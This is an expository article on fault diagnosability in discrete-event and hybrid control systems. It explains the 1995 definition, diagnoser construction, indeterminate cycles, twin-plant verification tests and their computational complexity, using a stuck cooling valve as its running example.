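# Fault diagnosability in discrete-event and hybrid control systems

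## What does it mean for a fault to be diagnosable?

A fault is diagnosable if an observer who sees only part of the system's behaviour is certain to learn of the fault within a bounded delay. Diagnosability depends on both the system and its sensors. Sensors seldom register a fault such as a jammed valve directly, so an operator or a monitoring program has to infer it from commands, flows, pressures and temperatures. Designers would like to know in advance that this inference will always succeed.

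The theory began with discrete-event systems, which are models with a finite set of states and jumps between them. Each jump is labeled with the name of an event. Researchers later extended the theory to hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities such as temperature evolve between jumps. Some now ask how much of it still applies when a trained neural network issues the commands or reads the sensors. The later versions are mostly variations on one definition from 1995.

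That definition came out of two contacts with industry, which Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018) recall in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*. Feng Lin spent the summer of 1992 at Ford, which wanted cars to diagnose faulty components while driving. In the academic year 1992–93, Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment, spent a sabbatical at the University of Michigan with Stéphane Lafortune, Demosthenis Teneketzis and two doctoral students, Meera Sampath and Raja Sengupta. Johnson Controls was interested in heating and ventilation plant, where technicians can hardly reach the faulty parts. Both companies had few sensors to work with, so they had to infer faults from a model. Control engineers at the time used detailed continuous models for this, and researchers in artificial intelligence used static ones. Sinnamohideen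 argued for a coarser model that still described change over time. A model made only of discrete jumps between states captures "sharp" faults well enough, such as a valve stuck open or a pump that fails to start. Slow faults, such as a drifting sensor, could be left to other methods.

### States, events and what the observer sees

A discrete-event model of this kind is an automaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of events, an initial state, and a rule that gives the next state for each event possible in the current state. The events in a run of the automaton, listed in order, form a string. The set of all strings the automaton can produce, with or without faults, is its language $L$.

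The modeller then divides the events into observable ones, which the observer sees, such as a command or a sensor signal, and unobservable ones. Faults are unobservable because, as Zaytoon and Lafortune (2013) explain in *Overview of fault diagnosis methods for Discrete Event Systems*, there would be nothing to diagnose if the observer could see them. Ordinary events are also unobservable when a sensor is missing or too expensive.

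Projection, written $P$, is the operation that deletes the unobservable events from a string and leaves what the observer sees. It works through the string one event at a time. The empty string projects to itself, and for a string $s$ followed by an event $e$,

$$P(se) = \begin{cases} P(s)\,e & \text{if } e \text{ is observable,}\\ P(s) & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

Two different strings can have the same projection, and all the difficulty of diagnosis comes from that.

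Take a valve that lets cooling water into a pipe. A controller issues the commands "open" and "close", and a sensor in the pipe signals "flow" or "dry". The healthy system goes round a cycle of four states:

N0 –open→ N1 –flow→ N2 –close→ N3 –dry→ N0

In N0, with the valve closed, the valve can stick shut. This is the unobservable fault $f$, and it takes the system from N0 to F0. The controller carries on as before, but no water comes:

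F0 –open→ F1 –dry→ F2 –close→ F3 –dry→ F0

The valve never recovers, so the system stays in the second cycle permanently. If the observer sees all four ordinary events, the string "$f$, open, dry" projects to "open, dry".

### The definition of 1995

Sampath and her colleagues published their definition in 1995. For a single fault $f$ it comes to this: $f$ is diagnosable in the language $L$, under the projection $P$, if

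$$(\exists n)\,(\forall s \text{ ending in } f)\,(\forall t \in L/s)\;\big[\,|t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every } \omega \in P^{-1}[P(st)] \cap L \text{ contains } f\,\big].$$

The string $s$ is a run of the system up to the moment of the fault. $L/s$ is the set of all continuations of $s$, and $|t|$ is the number of events in the continuation $t$. The set $P^{-1}[P(st)] \cap L$ contains every string the system could have produced that looks the same to the observer as $st$. The definition requires a number $n$ such that, once the fault has occurred and at least $n$ more events have followed, every string consistent with the observations includes the fault. The smallest such $n$ is the delay bound.

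Suppose all four ordinary events of the cooling valve are visible, and the valve sticks after some number of healthy cycles. The next event is "open", which a healthy system would also have produced, so the fault can't be diagnosed yet. The event after that is "dry". In a healthy cycle, "flow" always comes directly after "open", so every string that fits the observations now contains $f$, and later events can't change that. The diagnosis is certain two events after the fault, so the delay bound is 2.

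If the flow sensor is removed but the valve and controller are unchanged, the observer sees only the commands. The healthy and faulty cycles then both project to "open, close, open, close". For any $n$, after the valve has stuck and $n$ more events have occurred, a healthy run with the same number of commands still fits everything the observer has seen. No $n$ satisfies the definition, so the fault is not diagnosable.

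In computer security, this kind of confusion is the goal. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) defines a system as opaque if an outsider who watches it can never be certain that it is, was or will be in a secret state. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of the lack of diagnosability, since every secret run must look the same to the outsider as some non-secret run, whereas a single faulty run that looks the same as a normal one is enough to make a system undiagnosable.

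The number of events needed to diagnose a fault depends on whether unobservable events are counted. Suppose, as an intermediate case, that a cheaper sensor signals "flow" but not "dry". After the fault, the system produces "open", then an unobserved "dry", then "close". The observer sees "close" follow "open" with no "flow" between them and can conclude that the fault has occurred. By then three events have followed the fault, but only two were observable. Zaytoon and Lafortune define a fault as $n$-diagnosable when $n$ observable events suffice, while the 1995 formula includes every event.

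### What the definition takes for granted

The definition assumes that the system is "live" and "convergent", to use the terms in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025). In a live system, every state has at least one possible event. A convergent system has no cycle made up only of unobservable events, so it can't run forever without the observer seeing anything. The cooling valve satisfies both assumptions, even when only the commands are visible, because each of its two cycles contains an "open" and a "close".

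Without liveness, the formula can hold even though the observer has learned nothing. If the stuck valve halts the whole plant in F0, no continuation of length 1 or more exists, so the condition on such continuations holds automatically and the fault counts as diagnosable. Yoo and Garcia note in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded Diagnosis Delays* that assuming liveness loses no generality, because a modeller can add a silent loop to every dead end. The halted plant then stays in F0 forever, and the observer cannot distinguish it from a healthy plant that has not moved yet, so the fault is correctly classified as not diagnosable under the formula. However, convergence excludes such silent loops, so a modeller who adds them has to give up that second assumption.

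Convergence, the assumption that the model has no cycle of unobservable events, matters less to the definition than liveness does. If the system can enter such a cycle after a fault and before the fault is detected, the definition already rules out diagnosability, because events accumulate while the observer gains no evidence. Convergence is useful because it keeps the number of consecutive unobservable events below the number of states in the model, so a bound on the number of observed events implies a bound on the number of all events, and vice versa.

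Two further assumptions usually go unstated. One is that the observer receives each observable event at once. Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026) study delayed messages in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*. They use the 1995 definition, but with a fixed limit of $K$ steps in place of "some $n$". In their example of an air heating unit, a sensor reports dust, the fan begins to vibrate (which no sensor registers), the fan clogs (the fault), and a second sensor reports a high temperature. If messages arrive instantly, the temperature reading reveals the fault one step after it occurs. If $K$ is 3 and messages can take up to three steps, the central site may have received only the dust report three steps after the fault. The unit also sends that report while the fan still works, so the fault is not diagnosable within the limit.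 If messages take at most two steps, the temperature reading is sure to have arrived by then, and the fault is diagnosable.

The other unstated assumption is that the observer has no clock and notices only events. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, assumes instead that the observer notices every step, including steps that show nothing. One of Bollig's systems signals $p$ at every step, except that an error blanks out the signal once. An observer who counts steps detects the error immediately. Under projection, the blank step disappears, so the faulty run looks like an unbroken series of $p$ and no observer can ever detect the error. Whether a fault is diagnosable can therefore depend on which convention is used.

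### A property of the system, not an act of the observer

Diagnosability is a property of a system's model, so an engineer can establish it before the system runs, whereas an observer performs diagnosis during operation. Lafortune's (2013) encyclopedia entry, *Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems*, describes diagnosers as observers that track at run time whether a fault must have occurred, and diagnosability analysis as the off-line task of determining which events they will be able to diagnose.

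The two are nevertheless closely related. Bollig proves that a fault is diagnosable within $D$ steps exactly when a rule exists that maps each sequence of observations to "alarm" or "no alarm", always gives the alarm within $D$ steps after a fault, and never gives it on a healthy run. One direction is easy to see. If a run that has been faulty for $D$ steps and a healthy run produce the same observations, any rule must give the same output for both, so it either misses the fault in the first or raises a false alarm in the second. A better algorithm or more computing power therefore can't help the observer who sees only "open" and "close"; somebody has to add a sensor or change what the controller does.

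A proof of diagnosability is only as reliable as the model behind it. "Certain" means certain assuming that the system does nothing outside $L$. A fault that the modeller never thought of has no event in the model, so the definition does not apply to it. Zaytoon and Lafortune call an exhaustive and correct model of the faults unrealistic for real complex systems.

### One bound for all runs, or certainty some day

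In the 1995 formula, "there is an $n$" comes before "for every $s$", so the same bound on the delay must hold for every run in which the fault can occur. Yoo and Garcia considered the reverse order, which lets the bound depend on the system's history up to the fault. This condition is weaker in general, but the two are equivalent for finite automata. Yoo and Garcia also give a bound of $m^2$ on the delay in a diagnosable system with $m$ states.

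This follows from a counting argument. Suppose that a faulty run and a healthy run produce the same observations for more than $n^2$ steps after the fault. At each step, the two runs are in some pair of states. Only $n^2$ different pairs exist, so some pair must occur twice. The steps between the two occurrences form a loop, which the system can repeat indefinitely with the observations still matching. The faulty run therefore has a continuation on which the observer never detects the fault, so if the fault is detected on every run, detection takes at most $n^2$ steps.

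Bollig's notes contain a system, $S_4$, that seems to break this rule. It signals $p$ at every step, and at some step an invisible error $e$ may accompany the $p$. After an error the system goes on signalling $p$ for any finite number of steps and then switches to $r$ for ever. Without an error, $r$ never comes. In symbols, the possible infinite runs are

$$\{p\}^\omega \;+\; \{p\}^*\{p,e\}\{p\}^*\{r\}^\omega,$$

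where the star stands for any finite number of repetitions, $\omega$ for endless repetition, and the plus sign for "or". Every faulty run eventually reaches $r$, and $r$ proves the error, so the observer always learns of it in the end. But no bound exists. Whatever number of steps somebody proposes, some faulty run signals $p$ for longer than that.

Although $S_4$ has only a few states, the counting argument doesn't apply to it because the system's description includes a Büchi acceptance condition, which admits only infinite runs that visit certain marked states infinitely often. This condition excludes the run in which the error occurs and $p$ then repeats forever, which is the run the counting argument would construct. Without the condition, every infinite path through the automaton counts as a possible run, so the excluded run returns and $S_4$ has neither eventual nor bounded detection.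 Bollig states that, in general, the two notions coincide when all states are accepting and can differ only when acceptance conditions exclude some runs.

Eventual detection without a bound thus depends on the model's assumption that something will happen at some unspecified time. Such an assumption is of little use for most engineering purposes. In work linked to satellite projects, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues asked industrial experts what they wanted from an alarm. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) groups the answers into three patterns: the alarm comes exactly $d$ steps after the fault, within $d$ steps, or at some later time with no limit. The choice usually depends on the recovery procedure. In the paper's example, each of two sensors normally runs on its own battery, which lasts at most 10 time units after the generator that charges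 it fails. The alarm therefore has to come within 10 units if both sensors are to be switched to the other battery in time. The open-ended pattern suits conditions that have no automatic recovery and that engineers only want on record.

For repeated faults, the two notions differ even in a plain finite automaton. Yoo and Garcia describe a system that makes an unseen choice at the start between producing one fault or two before every visible signal $c$. An observer who has seen $c$ a hundred times knows that at least a hundred faults have occurred. If the system chose two, two hundred have occurred, and the observer will be sure of the last of them only after another hundred signals. In that case the observer eventually counts every fault, but the number not yet counted grows without limit.

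### Fault types and indicator events

The full 1995 definition allows for systems that can fail in more than one way. The modeller sorts the fault events into types, and each type must be diagnosable as that type within its own delay bound. Faults that call for the same repair normally go into the same type. Suppose the cooling system has a pump, and a dead pump leads to the same sequence as a stuck valve: open, dry, close, dry. If the engineer puts both faults into one type, "open, dry" reveals a fault of that type after two events. If they form two types, neither is diagnosable, because the observations never distinguish them. Bozzano and colleagues say that many practical requirements fall between these extremes. For example, an operator may need to know that the fault is in the power supply, but not whether a generator has stopped or its battery is leaking.

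Even for one fault type, the definition is demanding because it covers every run that ends in the fault and every possible continuation, however unlikely. The standard counterexample, which Bozzano and colleagues repeat, is a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until somebody tries to switch it on. The cooling valve has the same problem if we add an observable event "wait", which lets the controller pause and leaves the system in its current state, whether N0 or F0. The controller can then wait indefinitely after the fault. Since it could also do so in a healthy system, the fault is no longer diagnosable, even with every sensor in place. This result is strictly correct but unhelpful, because a stuck valve does no harm if nobody tries to open it.

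For such cases Sampath and her colleagues proposed a weaker definition. The modeller assigns to each fault type one or more indicator events, which are observable events that put the faulty part to use. The observer must become certain of the fault within a bounded number of steps after an indicator event follows it. If no indicator event ever follows the fault, the observer need not detect it. For the stuck valve, the natural indicator is "open". The next event, "dry", reveals the fault, so the system with pauses meets the weaker definition with a bound of 1. A badly chosen indicator can exempt exactly those runs in which the fault does damage, so the modeller has to choose indicators carefully.

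Bozzano and colleagues assess each run at each point in time instead of the system as a whole. They check whether a fault-free run could still explain what the observer has seen. Their "maximal" diagnoser raises the alarm as soon as no such explanation remains, and stays silent until then. This approach needs no list of indicators and detects faults where possible in systems that are diagnosable in most situations but not all, though it does not guarantee that a fault will ever trigger the alarm.

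## How does an observer infer a fault it cannot see?

An observer infers a hidden fault by elimination. It keeps a set of the states the system could be in, given the model and the events seen so far, and records for each state whether reaching it required a fault. Once every remaining state required the fault, the fault must have occurred. A diagnoser is an automaton with all these sets computed in advance. Sampath and her colleagues introduced it in 1995 together with the definition of diagnosability. Engineers can use it to check whether a fault is diagnosable before the system runs, and then to monitor the system as it runs.

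### Building the diagnoser

Lafortune and colleagues describe the construction in two stages. The first labels each state of the model "normal" or "faulty". The label changes to "faulty" when the fault occurs and never changes back. In the cooling valve, the state names already include the label, since N0 to N3 are normal and F0 to F3 are faulty. In other models, the same state can have either label. For example, the model of a pump that overheats once and then runs as before needs two copies of the running state. Labeling at most doubles the number of states.

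The second stage groups the labeled states into sets. The starting set contains the initial state and every state the system can reach from it through unobservable events alone. Each observable event replaces every state in the set with the states it leads to, and removes any state in which it cannot occur. The construction then adds every state the system can reach from these through unobservable events. Each distinct set becomes one state of the diagnoser, and the construction ends when no event produces a new set.

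For the cooling valve with all four ordinary events visible, the starting set is {N0, F0}, because the valve may stick before anything else happens. The event "open" turns this into {N1, F1}. If "flow" comes next, F1 drops out and only N2 remains. If "dry" comes next, N1 drops out and only F2 remains. Continuing in this way gives eight diagnoser states:

{N0, F0} –open→ {N1, F1} –flow→ {N2} –close→ {N3} –dry→ {N0, F0}

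{N1, F1} –dry→ {F2} –close→ {F3} –dry→ {F0} –open→ {F1} –dry→ {F2}

The diagnoser assigns a verdict to each set. Boussif (2016), in *Contributions to Model-Based Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, writes this as a function with three values: "yes" if every string that fits the observations contains the fault, "no" if none does, and "?" otherwise. After "open, dry" the valve's diagnoser outputs "yes", and the output stays "yes" because a faulty state leads only to faulty states. A "?" can still change to "no", as it does when "flow" follows "open".

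In the version Boussif describes, each set holds only the states that the last observed event leads to directly. The valve's starting set is then {N0}, and the verdict is "no". This verdict means only that the fault had not occurred by the last observed event, so the valve may have stuck since then. The valve's diagnoser has eight states under either convention.

A correct diagnoser never raises a false alarm, even if the fault is not diagnosable. In that case, however, its verdict may stay at "?" forever.

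### Indeterminate cycles

If the observer sees only the commands, three sets are enough:

{N0, F0} –open→ {N1, N2, F1, F2} –close→ {N3, N0, F3, F0} –open→ {N1, N2, F1, F2}

After "open", the system is in N1 or F1, or it has moved unseen to N2 or F2. Both healthy and faulty states remain possible after the next command. The diagnoser alternates between its last two states forever, and its verdict is always "?".

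Sampath and her colleagues called such a loop an indeterminate cycle. Every diagnoser state in it is uncertain, meaning it contains both normal and faulty members. The system also has two loops that produce the observations in the diagnoser's loop, one through normal states and one through faulty states. In this example, they are the valve's healthy cycle and its stuck cycle. A fault is diagnosable exactly when the diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle.

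One half of this equivalence is easy to prove. All members of a diagnoser state are reached by runs that produce the same observations. So if an indeterminate cycle exists, some faulty run reaches the faulty loop and a healthy run with the same observations reaches the healthy loop. Both runs can repeat their loops indefinitely. If one loop closes after two rounds of the diagnoser's cycle and the other after three, they are back in step after six. For any proposed delay bound, the faulty run can therefore continue past it while a healthy run still produces the same observations.

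For the other half, suppose the fault is not diagnosable. Then for any $n$, some faulty run continues for $n$ events after the fault while a healthy run produces the same observations. The counting argument that bounded the delay applies again, with the diagnoser state added to each pair of system states: in a long enough run, some combination of the three must recur. The diagnoser state always contains both system states, so it is uncertain. Between the two occurrences of the combination, the faulty and healthy runs each complete a loop while the diagnoser completes a cycle of uncertain states, which is therefore an indeterminate cycle. The argument relies on the convergence assumption, which ensures that a long run contains many observed events.

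### Loops that do no harm

A system can be diagnosable even if its diagnoser repeatedly passes through uncertain states. With all four events visible, the diagnoser for a healthy valve passes through {N0, F0} and {N1, F1} in every cycle, and each time the event "flow" resolves the uncertainty.

Even a loop made up entirely of uncertain states can be harmless. Suppose the observer sees "open" and "dry" but neither "flow" nor "close". A healthy valve then produces "open, dry, open, dry", and a stuck one "open, dry, dry, open, dry, dry". While the valve works, the diagnoser alternates between two uncertain states:

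{N1, N2, N3, F1} –dry→ {N0, F0, F2, F3} –open→ {N1, N2, N3, F1}

The observer can never be sure that the valve is healthy, because the valve may have just stuck. If it has stuck, it produces a second "dry" in a row, which a healthy valve never does, and the diagnoser moves to {F0}. The delay bound is 4, counting the unseen "close". No faulty loop in the system produces "open, dry, open, dry", so the cycle is not indeterminate. The faulty member F1 appears in every round of the cycle, but each time it stands for a valve that has only just stuck.

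A cycle of uncertain states always contains a matching loop of normal states, but it may not contain a faulty one. A normal state can have only normal predecessors, so tracing the normal members backwards round the cycle must eventually lead to one of them a second time. Tracing the faulty members backwards may not, because a faulty member can have a normal predecessor, from which the fault has just taken the system.

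However, an indeterminate cycle can still prevent diagnosis even if the diagnoser has a way out of it. Boussif describes a model, adapted from the 1995 paper, in which the fault can occur either before or after the first observable event, $a$. If it occurs after $a$, the system soon produces an event $t$ that reveals the fault. If it occurs before $a$, the system can repeat "b, d" for ever, just as a healthy one can. The diagnoser has an exit to a state where the fault is certain, but a system that failed before $a$ may never take it, so the fault is not diagnosable.

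To tell whether a cycle in the diagnoser is indeterminate, one must also check the corresponding loops in the labeled model. Lafortune and colleagues mention an "extended diagnoser", credited to Sampath, which also records the predecessor of each member, so the test can be done without the labeled model. Boussif's variant separates the normal and faulty members of each set, so that one can follow normal and faulty runs separately. Its algorithm looks for indeterminate cycles while building the diagnoser, which often saves work when the fault is not diagnosable.

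### How large a diagnoser can become

A model with $n$ states has up to $2n$ labeled states, which can form $2^{2n}$ different sets. With $k$ fault types, each state can be labeled with any combination of them, so there can be up to $2^{n \cdot 2^k}$ sets. Boussif describes the complexity as exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of fault types.

Small models can come close to this growth. For example, a press might stamp large and small parts while a sensor reports the size of each. Any large part may crack the die, and no sensor registers the crack. A cracked die stamps exactly 19 more parts and then visibly breaks. The model needs 23 states: 20 for the cracked die, one for each number of parts stamped since the crack (0 to 19); two for the sound die, depending on whether the last part was large; and one for the broken die. The observer must allow for a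 crack at any of the large parts among the last 20. Each pattern of large and small parts over those 20 therefore gives a different set of possible states, and there are $2^{20}$ such patterns, more than a million.

Almost all of these sets have the same verdict, "?", and an alarm that went off only when the die broke would need just two states, so a diagnoser can sometimes be made much smaller. *Diagnoser Reduction of Discrete-Event Systems* (Vasconcellos, 2020) proposes an algorithm that computes a smaller deterministic diagnoser, because the usual one can use too much memory in complex systems.

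Worst cases may also be rare. The simplex method for linear programming has an exponential worst case but works very well in practice. Clavijo (2014) asked whether the same is true of diagnosers in the doctoral thesis *Aspectos computacionais associados à implementação de algoritmos para sistemas a eventos discretos*, which compares them with twin plants. A twin plant, or verifier, is another way to test diagnosability, and it runs a faulty and a healthy copy of the model side by side.

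Clavijo began with very small automata and generated all of them. The counts exclude automata with dead ends, with events that never occur, or with unobservable cycles that contain the fault. For four states and three events, one of them unobservable, this left 4,577,395 automata out of 23,846,125. Their diagnosers had 8.7 states on average, and the largest had 53, although the theoretical limit is 256. Some of the other results are as follows, with the fault included among the unobservable events:

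| States | Events | Unobservable events | Diagnoser: mean (largest) | Twin plant: mean (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 8.4 (21) | 8.9 (12) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.8 (20) | 12.4 (18) |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 (9) | 12.5 (18) |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8.7 (53) | 12.8 (20) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 (16) | 19.0 (32) |

Diagnosers shrink as more events become unobservable, because the observer can tell fewer histories apart. The cooling valve's diagnoser, for example, has eight states when all four ordinary events are visible and three when only the commands are. A small diagnoser can therefore indicate poor sensors. Twin plants grow instead, because each copy of the model can make more moves without the other. Diagnoser sizes also vary much more than twin plant sizes. They roughly follow a lognormal distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones.

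For bigger automata, with up to 64 states and 24 events, Clavijo drew 1,660 random samples of 10,000 each. The average twin plant grew in proportion to $n^2$. The average diagnoser, in the least favourable case of a single unobservable event, grew roughly as

$$n^{\,0.77 \ln k + 0.63},$$

where $k$ is now the number of events. With six events this is about $n^2$, the same as for the twin plant, and with 24 events about $n^3$. For two or three events the measured growth was slower than the formula gives. So the average is polynomial in the number of states for any fixed number of events, but the exponent keeps rising as events are added. Clavijo offers the formula as a conjecture beyond the sizes tested.

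It is doubtful how far this applies to real plants, because engineers combine models of individual components rather than drawing models at random. The number of states multiplies with each component added. Rintanen points out in *Diagnosers and Diagnosability of Succinct Transition Systems* that such a compact description can be exponentially smaller than the state space it describes. Even a diagnoser that grew only as $n^2$ would then be far too large to store.

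*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) gives the example of a power network with over 10,000 components. A component has well over 100 states and nine possible fault events on average. The paper estimates that the diagnoser would have about $10^{50,000}$ states. This rough figure counts each combination of component states and past faults once. A diagnoser state is a set of such combinations, so the worst case is higher.

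### Tracking the set online

Nobody has to store the whole diagnoser to monitor a system. In any one run the observer passes through a single sequence of sets, and it can compute each set when it needs it. Let $\text{next}_o(B)$ be the labeled states that the observed event $o$ leads to from the set $B$, and let $\text{silent}(B)$ be $B$ together with everything reachable from it through unobservable events. The observer starts with $B_0 = \text{silent}(\{x_0\})$, where $x_0$ is the initial state, and after the $i$-th observed event $o_i$ it computes

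$$B_i = \text{silent}(\text{next}_{o_i}(B_{i-1})).$$

This is the same update that builds the diagnoser, applied only to events that actually occur, and it gives the same verdicts. In the press example, the observer holds one set of at most 21 states at a time instead of a table of over a million sets. However, it does more computation at each event than a stored diagnoser, which only looks up its next state.

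Online tracking also works with imperfect records. In the power network, many messages carry the same time stamp, so their order is unknown, but the original diagnoser requires a single sequence. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* describes how an observer can handle such a batch by computing the set for each possible order and taking the union of these sets.

For a network of that size, even one set may be too large to list. One remedy is to store it as a binary decision diagram, a graph that can represent a very large set compactly when the set has a regular structure. Another is to keep no set and search instead for explanations of the observations. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* develops this second approach. One of its algorithms starts from the hypothesis that no fault has occurred and uses a solver for logical formulas to check whether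 the model allows a fault-free run that matches the observations. If no such run exists, a fault must have occurred, and the algorithm tests hypotheses with one fault, then with more. A failed test can also yield a reason, for example that one of two particular faults must have occurred, which rules out many other hypotheses at once.

The solver needs a limit on the length of the runs it considers. In the power network, no component can make more than seven moves between two observations, so the formula has to cover seven steps for each observation. The formula therefore grows with the length of the record, while an observer that tracks the set can discard each event after the update.

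## How is diagnosability tested before a system runs?

A fault is diagnosable exactly when the model contains no endless faulty run that produces the same observations as a healthy run. An engineer can search for such a pair of runs without building the diagnoser, which can be exponentially large. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001) turned this search into the first test that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*.

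### Searching for a matching pair of runs

The search takes place in a twin plant, two copies of the model running side by side. The faulty copy can do everything the system can do, including fail, while the healthy copy cannot fail. Observable events must occur in both copies at once, but either copy can make an unobservable move on its own. Every path through the twin plant therefore represents two runs with the same projection. Yoo and Lafortune published a similar structure in 2002 and called it a verifier.

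By the counting argument from the first section, two runs that match forever must return to a pair of states they have already visited. The test therefore looks for a path on which the faulty copy fails and which later enters a loop. When only the commands are visible, the cooling valve has such a path. The state of the faulty copy comes first in each pair:

(N0, N0) –f→ (F0, N0) –open→ (F1, N1) –dry→ (F2, N1) –flow→ (F2, N2) –close→ (F3, N3) –dry→ (F0, N3) –dry→ (F0, N0)

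Both copies execute "open" and "close" together. The faulty copy produces the first "dry" and the healthy copy produces "flow", and at the end each copy produces its own "dry". The path then returns to (F0, N0) and can repeat any number of times. The observer sees "open, close, open, close" from both copies.

With all four events visible, the path stops at (F1, N1), where the faulty copy can produce only "dry" and the healthy copy only "flow". Both events are now observable, so neither copy can move unless the other produces the same event. No loop follows the fault, so the fault is diagnosable. The twin plant also gives the exact delay bound, which is one more than the largest number of events the faulty copy can produce after the fault while the healthy copy still matches it. Here the faulty copy can produce only "open", so the bound is 2, as before.

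### The test as a search for accepting loops

In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, Cassez recasts the test as a standard problem from program verification. The method adds two bits of memory to the twin plant. One records whether the faulty copy has failed, and the other records whether that copy took part in the last move. A state is accepting if both bits are set. The fault is diagnosable exactly when no infinite run visits accepting states infinitely often, which means that no reachable loop contains an accepting state.

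The enlarged automaton is at most four times the square of the size of the model. Standard algorithms find accepting loops in time proportional to the size of the automaton they search, so the test takes time quadratic in the size of the model. Engineers can also run it on existing model checkers such as SPIN, which search a model for forbidden runs. If the fault is not diagnosable, the model checker returns the two matching runs, so the engineer can see which behaviours the sensors cannot tell apart.

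The same counting argument limits the detection delay. Once the fault has occurred, the enlarged automaton has at most $2|Q|^2$ states left to visit, where $|Q|$ is the number of states in the model, so a diagnosable fault is always detected within $2|Q|^2$ events, including unobservable ones.

For the valve's 8 states this gives 128, but the true bound is 2. The second memory bit doubles the figure, and Yoo and Garcia's bound of $m^2$ lowers it to 64. After a fault, the faulty copy is in one of the four F states and the healthy copy is in one of the four N states, so at most 16 of the 64 pairs can occur. The twin plant reaches two of them when every sensor works. The general bound is therefore a poor estimate of how long an operator will have to wait, but it guarantees that the wait is finite.

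Where recovery has a deadline, faults must be detected within $\Delta$ events. Cassez tests this by replacing the first memory bit with a counter that starts at the fault and stops at $\Delta + 1$. If the twin plant can reach a pair with the counter at its limit, some faulty run goes undetected for more than $\Delta$ events. The counter makes the automaton larger, and the test's running time can rise to the fourth power of the model's size. It rises no further, because the test without a counter gives the same result for any $\Delta$ of $2|Q|^2$ or more.

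### Why the test is cheaper than the diagnoser

A diagnoser needs a separate state for each set of possibilities that could arise. But one faulty and one healthy explanation of the same observations are enough to prove that a fault is not diagnosable, so the test can check pairs of states instead of whole sets.

The model of the stamping press from the previous section has 23 states, two of which belong to a sound die. Its diagnoser has over a million states, but its twin plant has at most 46 pairs of states, because the healthy copy never leaves the two sound states. Testing for several types of fault also takes little computation, since the engineer runs one test per type and treats all other faults as ordinary unobservable events.

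*A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (Zhang, 2020) lists testing diagnosability with a single observer as NL-complete. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size, if the machine is allowed to guess. Here it guesses a path through the twin plant and stores only the current pair of states and the pair to which it must return. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, which includes deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed graph. The problem is much harder with several observers that don't pool what they see.

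All these figures measure a model's size by its number of states. Rintanen and Grastien note in *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms* that testing diagnosability is PSPACE-complete for the compact descriptions engineers usually write, in terms of components or state variables. In practice, every known method can therefore take exponential time on these descriptions. They put the practical limit for listing all pairs of states at about 10,000 states, which give a hundred million pairs. Computers have more memory now, but adding a few components to the plant soon uses it up.

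Rintanen and Grastien avoid listing every state by writing the search as a logical formula. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the twin plant has a path of $n$ steps that contains the fault and ends in a loop, and a solver tries $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. They tested this on chains of identical components with six states each. Forty components have up to $6^{40}$ joint states, about $10^{31}$, but the formula for $n = 3$ has only 31,683 variables. A matching pair of runs appeared at $n = 4$ however many components they added, because the fault and the healthy behaviour it was confused with involved only a small part of the chain.

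The method is much better at finding a counterexample than at proving that none exists. For a proof, the solver might have to go up to $n = 2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of two-valued state variables. Rintanen and Grastien propose starting instead from a set known to contain all reachable pairs, and perhaps some unreachable ones. If no faulty run from any pair in this set can be matched for $n$ steps after the fault, the fault is diagnosable. If some run can, the result may be due to an unreachable pair, and the engineer has to try again with a tighter set.

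### Systems that halt or run on unobserved

The tests of 2001 and 2002 both assume that the system never halts and has no loop of unobservable events. *A unified concurrent-composition method* (Zhang, 2021) attributes these assumptions to information missing from the structures the tests use. The twin plant of Jiang and colleagues matches up only the observable moves, while the verifier includes unobservable moves but doesn't record which copy made them. Cassez and Tripakis removed both assumptions in 2008 by tracking which copy moved, which is what Cassez's second memory bit is for. In Zhang's version, a fault in any finite automaton is undiagnosable exactly when the twin plant has a path on which the faulty copy fails and then enters a loop in which the faulty copy makes at least one move.

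A variant of the cooling valve example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a stuck valve halts the whole plant in F0, while a healthy plant in N0 can run a self-check that no sensor registers. In the pair (F0, N0), the healthy copy can repeat its self-check forever while the faulty copy stands still, which creates a loop after the fault without making the faulty run any longer. Under the 1995 formula the fault counts as diagnosable, as does any fault that immediately halts the plant. A test that treats every loop after a fault as proof that the fault is undiagnosable would classify this one as undiagnosable.

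*A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) gives a counterexample of this kind to a widely used algorithm that Moreira, Jesus and Basilio published in 2011 and said needed neither assumption. As Zhang describes it, the algorithm looks for a loop that contains a state labeled faulty followed by an event, which may belong to the healthy copy. The criticism is open to question, because Zhang's 2020 paper described what appears to be the same algorithm as needing neither assumption and as equivalent to that paper's own. If the event in the loop must belong to the faulty copy, the algorithm handles the counterexample correctly, so this detail is worth checking before programming the test.

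Zhang's second objection is that a common repair for systems that halt, adding an unobservable self-loop at every dead end, can change whether a system is diagnosable. Cassez recommends this repair, arguing that it can't affect diagnosability because it leaves the observations unchanged. But the halted plant in the first section went from diagnosable to not diagnosable when it gained such a loop. The 2020 paper gives an even smaller example with the same result, a system that makes one unobservable move, either the fault or something harmless, and then halts.

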